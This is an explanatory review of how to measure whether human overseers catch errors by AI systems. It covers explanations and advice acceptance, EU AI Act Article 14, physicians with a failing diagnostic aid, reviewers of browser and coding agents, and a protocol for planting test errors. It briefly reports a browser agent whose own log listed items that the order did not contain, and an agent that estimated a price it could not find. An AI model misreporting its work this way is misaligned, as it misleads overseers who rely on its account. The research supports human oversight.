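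Explanations made people more likely to accept advice in both experiments. The increases in sensitivity were small, and neither is firm evidence of better judgement. The larger increase, for highlighted words, comes from an experiment in which each person contributed only about four cases to each rate. Together with the random heatmap result, these findings suggest that explanations often work by making the system more persuasive.

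The general warning in Vicente and Matute's second experiment is the best candidate for a real improvement in sensitivity. Under the model, if people had only become stricter, they would have rejected about 3% of correct advice, but they rejected only about 1.5%. However, when the hit rate is this close to 1, tiny changes in it have a large effect on d′. Individual results also varied widely, apparently because some people followed the AI's errors nearly every time and others hardly ever did, so a single d′ for the whole group describes few people well. The third experiment did not reproduce the improvement.

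Benk and Miller's recommendations changed response bias, but only the bias towards reporting a theme. In theory, displayed confidence is the most likely to raise sensitivity, because it gives people information about whether a particular answer is right. A warning at the start of a session applies equally to every recommendation, so it can improve sensitivity only by getting people to look harder at evidence they already have. People could do that with the coloured cells in the tissue samples, but much less easily with a convincing fake photograph.

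## Testing people who oversee AI systems

A hospital that appoints someone to oversee a diagnostic program needs to know how many of the program's errors that person will catch. Langer and colleagues argue that oversight is effective only if it reliably reduces the risks of using a system, which depends on the overseer reliably detecting errors. They therefore use error coding, so response bias is the overseer's readiness to report an error.

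### What makes errors easier to catch

Langer and colleagues sort the influences on sensitivity and response bias into those of the task, the system and the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which Langer and Baum co-wrote, gives many concrete examples. In signal detection terms, some should mainly change sensitivity and others mainly response bias:

| | Mainly sensitivity | Mainly response bias |
|---|---|---|
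| Task | How long before the harm a warning sign appears | How costly a missed error or a needless intervention seems |
| System | Whether it shows valid confidence estimates, and whether warning signs are scattered across several screens | How much effort an override takes |
| Person | Knowledge of the field, and training in what to look for | Tolerance of risk, and sense of responsibility |

An overseer who can't tell good outputs from bad needs better information or training. But training won't help much if the overseer notices problems and approves the outputs anyway because the employer rewards speed.

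*Keeping an Eye on AI* also breaks monitoring into steps. Overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. A low detection rate doesn't show which step failed, so a useful test also records what the overseer looked at.

### From detection to prevention

An overseer can spot an error and still fail to prevent harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to change the outcome (causal power), know enough about the risk and how to avert it (epistemic access), be able to choose an action and carry it out (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

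Detecting errors is only part of epistemic access. A person who sees the error but whose stop button doesn't work lacks causal power. Someone whose job is too dull for any normal person to stay attentive lacks self-control in this sense, however conscientious they are.

In numbers:

share of errors prevented = share detected × share of detected errors that the overseer corrects

An overseer who detects 80% of errors but can correct only half of those in time stops 40% of errors from causing harm. An experiment with "accept" and "reject" buttons therefore fully measures an overseer's ability to prevent harm only if pressing "reject" is enough to stop it.

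### Unfairness needs a standard

There is usually a fact to check a medical diagnosis against, but unfairness has several competing definitions. Langer and colleagues point out that somebody has to choose one before anyone can count hits and false alarms.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss an example from Langer and colleagues. Ten women and ten men apply for a job, and an AI system selects three of the women and four of the men for interview. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.40, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. If the company that built the system has set a minimum ratio above 75%, the overseer has numerical evidence of unfairness.

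The overseer might still reasonably disagree. If the employer had drawn the seven names at random, women would have received three or fewer places half the time. Whether the result counts as unfair can also depend on the fairness rule. Suppose exactly three of the women and four of the men were qualified, and the system picked those seven. The result breaks a rule that selection rates must be equal, but it satisfies a rule that qualified women and qualified men must have equal chances. An overseer who reports it as unfair scores a hit under the first rule and a false alarm under the second.

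Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether an overseer at the company using the system is bound by the builder's definition of fairness. Until somebody settles that, two testers could give the same overseer very different scores.

This kind of unfairness is also a property of a group of decisions, so a whole round of job applications may count as only one trial. Collecting enough trials for a reliable rate could take years of real recruitment or a large set of invented applications.

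### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including uses in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

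Under the Article, as summarised in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), overseers should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its outputs correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated outputs too much. They should also be able to disregard or override an output and stop the system.

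These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Article 14 sets no minimum rate of error detection. An arrangement could comply whether its overseer catches 95% of errors or 30%, depending on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively". The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), interprets effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, but it also sets no numerical threshold. This test is demanding in principle because the organisation would have to compare outcomes with and without the overseer.

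### Checklists or experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist with items such as "the overseer has been made aware of automation bias" or "there is a stop button". Or researchers could have overseers work with the system for a set period and measure whether they detect and correct errors.

Checklists are cheap and familiar, and small companies can use them without hiring psychologists. But a company can tick every box while its overseer misses most errors. Telling Peters and Scharlau's participants to be sceptical made almost no difference to how well they judged advice, so a record that someone received a warning is weak evidence that they can act on it. A complete checklist may also be impossible to write, because there is no natural limit to the skills, working hours and interface features it could cover.

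Experiments measure the skill that matters for oversight, telling correct advice from incorrect advice, but they need expertise, time and many trials. The results may not transfer from one hospital to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiments. An update to the system or a change of staff could invalidate an old result.

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can clearly pass oversight that doesn't work, and then no experiment would be run. It would be better to run experiments for any system whose missed errors could seriously injure people, whatever the checklist result.

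They also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation could later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible. Writing down the required rates before the test makes that harder.

### Physicians and a failing system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal. Participants also saw a graph of each sound and a recommendation that appeared to come from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

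The sounds came in four blocks of ten. The system was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their mind.

Physicians' accuracy with advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so physicians were correct only when they rejected the advice, and the 58% is their correct-rejection rate. A physician could have scored 100% in that block by rejecting every recommendation without considering it. Hit rate, sensitivity and response bias cannot be calculated for the block because it contained no correct advice to accept.

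In the first block, a physician who accepted every recommendation would have scored 90%. Participants actually scored 81%, so they rejected somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of the right recommendations, depending on how many participants caught the one wrong one. Each person saw 20 right and 10 wrong recommendations over the first three blocks. Schlicker and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could calculate both rates for those blocks.

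#### Asking for a judgement first

In the last block of Schlicker and colleagues' study, physicians who answered before seeing the advice had a correct-rejection rate of 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The researchers had expected answering first to make physicians better at rejecting wrong advice.

The evidence that answering first does harm is weak. The effect of the order differed significantly across the four blocks (p = 0.037), but the gap in the last block has a 95% interval of about −2 to +27 points, estimated from the reported averages and spreads. The result is better evidence that answering first didn't help much in that block.

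The same group's first answers, given before they saw the advice, did not become significantly less accurate over the session (p = 0.444). From the second block onwards, accuracy with advice was below this unaided baseline. In the last block, wrong advice could contradict only right answers, so the drop in accuracy between first and final answers came from physicians giving up right answers after seeing the advice.

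The physicians' confidence in their first answers fell over the session, although those answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. This is plausible, but they call it exploratory. Only 6 of the 48 said the system had got worse when asked an open question afterwards, and 18 did when asked directly whether it had changed.

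#### The mismatched sound and image

In the last block, Schlicker and colleagues deliberately showed a graph from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong. The system was also always wrong in that block, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the result.

The mismatch could have helped physicians by making them suspicious, or hurt them by misleading them. The accuracy of the first answers stayed steady even though the physicians who gave them had the same mismatched material, which is evidence against a large harmful effect. The blocks also always came in the same order, so tiredness and practice could have affected the results.

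#### Two criteria of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight might count as successful if the person and the system together do better than the system alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants working with the system did no better than the system alone, and in the other three blocks they did worse than people working alone.

An organisation should compare overseers' performance with both the system's performance alone and their own unaided performance, because neither comparison is enough by itself. Anyone who rejects a single recommendation from a system that is always wrong will outperform it, while a careless overseer who accepts everything from an excellent system will usually do better than they would unaided. For the same reason, the organisation should test overseers with the system working normally as well as with it failing.

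#### Who can notice a decline

It may be unrealistic to expect one physician to notice that a system is getting worse. Ten cases is a small sample, and physicians rarely learn the right answer straight away. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such changes because they can monitor many cases together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* similarly distinguishes overseeing single outputs in real time from watching a system's behaviour over weeks.

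Physicians' own decisions can help reveal a drop in the system's accuracy. If they reject 10% of right advice and 58% of wrong advice, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% raises the share of recommendations they reject from about 15% to about 29%. A hospital with 500 recommendations a week would see that increase clearly, even if no physician had noticed a change. This works only if the hospital records rejections and someone looks at the totals.

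### Why agents are harder to score

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, such as searching websites, editing files or running code, and may return only the finished result. The person who gave it the task often has to oversee it too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this task overwhelms people. Agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them, and repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop reading what they approve. Nobody can list all the possible failures in advance, because agents are meant to work out for themselves how to do a task. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but the lack of a complete list of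 failures creates a problem for measurement.

In error coding, a correct rejection means leaving a sound part of the work alone, so the correct-rejection rate requires a count of all the sound parts. The rate is undefined when the work has no natural unit to count. A diagnosis is one item, but an agent's run could be counted as one result, 25 decisions or 500 logged actions, and an error could also be something the agent never did.

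The same review can get very different scores depending on which unit the tester counts. Suppose a reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted errors and raises 5 false reports. If the tester counts 25 sound decisions, the false-alarm rate is 20% and d′ is about 1.1. If the tester counts 500 sound actions, the false-alarm rate is 1% and d′ is about 2.6.

In advice coding, the correct-rejection rate is the share of errors caught. It is easier to adapt than the hit rate, but calculating it requires knowing every error. This is possible when the errors are planted, but a real run may contain errors that nobody ever finds. One early mistake can also cause several later ones, so people may disagree about how many errors to count.

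### Counting detections and false reports

Radiologists had this problem long before AI agents. A chest X-ray may show several nodules or none, and a reader could mark any spot on it. In a free-response study, readers mark every spot they find suspicious and rate how sure they are. A mark close enough to a real lesion counts as a detection, and every other mark counts as a false report. Two figures replace the usual pair of rates:

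detection rate = lesions found ÷ all lesions

false reports per image = false reports ÷ number of images

Nobody has to count the healthy spots. For an agent, the lesion becomes an error and the image becomes a run. Suppose a reviewer examines 40 runs, 20 with one planted error each and 20 that independent experts found to be free of errors:

| Reports counted | Errors found (of 20) | False reports in 40 runs | False reports per run | Error-free runs with a false report (of 20) |
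|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 8 | 4 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Also probable | 12 | 16 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Also possible | 15 | 48 | 1.2 | 13 |

As with confidence ratings for ordinary advice, each row represents a more lenient threshold for reporting an error than the one before. Plotting the detection rate against false reports per run gives a free-response curve. Unlike the false-alarm rate on an ordinary ROC graph, the number of false reports per run has no upper limit. The last column instead gives the proportion of error-free runs with at least one false report, which is always between 0 and 1.

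The method needs a rule for what counts as finding an error. Radiologists count a mark as a hit if it falls within a set distance of the abnormality on the image. A tester of agents has to decide whether the reviewer must name the faulty step or only say that the total looks wrong. If one bad step spoils five later ones, the tester should count reports about any of the six as one detection, because otherwise a single error could be counted six times.

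False reports per run still depend on how long the runs are, so comparisons are fair only between reviewers who saw similar runs.

### People reviewing computer-use agents

The simplest solution is to treat the whole run as one item and ask whether the result is correct. The hit rate and correct-rejection rate can then be calculated as usual. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) did this in two of its three studies of Magentic-UI, a system that operates a web browser for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

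In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, most often because the agent had failed to find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six people affected noticed the error, but none of those three found the correct answer.

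Another participant asked for a pizza, but the order also included garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, but the browser showed only two. A reviewer who relies on an agent's own account can't catch errors in it.

The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited text justified the answer, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The counts follow from the reported percentages:

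| Summary | Correct judgements on wrong results | Correct judgements on right results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Cited text | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

People did best on both rates with the specification, so it didn't just make them stricter. But each summary came with different tasks, and the specification's tasks may have been easier to judge. For some tasks the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement. When people approved a wrong result, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, which may be why they did so badly with the flowchart.

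#### More confidence without more detection

The third study tested an improved specification, linked to the agent's log and screenshots, against a version of the original interface. Each person judged four results with each interface, two right and two wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The reported averages are detailed enough to recover the counts behind this:

| | Original interface | New interface |
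|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong results rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a right result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Time to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The number of errors caught did not change. The gain in accuracy came from two fewer false rejections, which could easily be chance.

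The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original interface, people were clearly less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a right one, so an organisation could have sent low-confidence acceptances to a second reviewer and caught some of the missed errors. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. However, each figure for missed errors comes from only 11 decisions, and the 95% interval for the increase barely excludes zero. The time saving is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero.

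The three studies also showed that what counts as correct can change during a task. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that this was good enough. Others changed their request after seeing a partial result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their scoring in the first study to reflect such changes. In a workplace test, the reviewer should write down the requirements before seeing the result, and the tester should record later changes separately.

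### People reviewing code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which the check did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

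People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 they missed. Their average confidence was only slightly higher on the defects they fixed, so confidence ratings would have been a poor way to find the missed ones.

Time was more informative. People spent 10.8 minutes on defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. The longer figure includes time spent repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking catches more defects.

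Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where each review broke down:

| Stage reached | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| A check relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| A check that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 |
| The person fixed it | 26 |

People made the other two repairs in different ways. Almost everyone checked something, but in 23 cases people only did generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it immediately, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. In five cases people produced output that showed the problem but misread it.

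A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because only six people had a correct task in between.

Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised the defect more often when they checked, though they didn't check more often. That could be real learning, but it could also be an effect of the test itself, since one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

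The main results don't say how often people needlessly changed correct code. They therefore give a correct-rejection rate (39%) without a hit rate.

The choice of defects mattered more than the programmers' experience. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. An organisation could therefore produce a low or high detection rate by choosing which defects to plant.

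### A test protocol

An organisation that wants to test its own overseers could proceed as follows.

1. Define an error, including the fairness standard if there is one, and decide whether the unit is a single output, a group of decisions or a whole run. *Keeping an Eye on AI* provides a template for recording who monitors what, when they should intervene and what authority they have. When its authors tried it on a hiring system, they found two overseers who could each have left a problem to the other.

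2. Set the required rates before collecting data. These should include a minimum share of errors caught and a maximum share of needless rejections (or of false reports per run), based on the harm each would do.

3. Collect real errors from past work, with correct answers from independent experts, and plant others for failures that are rare but serious. Try them out on people who won't take the test, and choose a range from obvious to subtle. Report the detection rate for each type, because an average over easy and hard errors says little.

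4. Test the people who will do the job, with their usual interface, workload and time limits. Include periods in which the system works normally and periods in which it gets worse.

5. Record whether the overseer looked in the right place, recognised the error, intervened and prevented the harm. Record time and confidence as well, and keep the trial order.

6. Have some people judge similar cases without the system, and score the system alone on the same cases. This allows both of Schlicker and colleagues' comparisons.

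7. Calculate both rates with intervals that allow for repeated decisions by the same person, and judge the result by the worse end of each interval.

For example, 20 overseers might each review 60 outputs, 12 of them wrong, which gives 240 decisions about wrong outputs. If decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, these provide about as much information as 114 independent decisions. If the overseers catch 80% of the wrong outputs, the margin of error is about 7 points. The organisation could then claim with reasonable confidence that they catch more than 70% of errors like those in the test, but not that they catch more than 75%.

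The test should also measure how much work the overseers have to do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an evaluation called READY in which two systems had almost the same accuracy, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. A team with time to review only 30% of the work could reach that reliability only with the second system.

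Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI weakens the skills needed for oversight. If they are right, someone who passes the test in the first month may not pass it a year later. The organisation should repeat the test at fixed intervals and after any major change to the system or the staff.

### Planting errors in live work

Planting occasional errors in overseers' ordinary work shows how they normally perform, whereas a separate test session shows what they can do when they know they are being watched. Airport security already tests screeners during ordinary work, using software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans and notifies the screener afterwards.

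The most serious risk is that an overseer misses a planted error and it reaches a patient or a customer. The organisation needs an automatic step after the overseer that removes every planted error, and it should test that step before planting any errors. If there is no point at which the error can be removed safely, the organisation should not plant one in live work. Tests of agents that act in the world usually need an isolated copy of the system, because later steps may build on the error before anybody can withdraw it.

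Planted errors can also contaminate records. They must not enter a patient's file, the statistics on the system's accuracy or the data that developers use to retrain it.

Planting errors to test overseers can distort the measurement. Overseers may learn what planted errors look like and catch those while missing real ones. A planted error may also make them more attentive for the next few cases, as visible failures seem to have done for the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied, so the detection rate right afterwards could be too high. Planted errors also make errors more frequent, which can make overseers stricter. They should therefore be rare, but then it takes months to collect a reliable rate.

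Staff should know in advance that they will see planted errors, but not when, and how the organisation will use the results. If they can lose their jobs for missing one, they have good reason to reject anything doubtful, which protects their scores but harms the people waiting for a correct decision.
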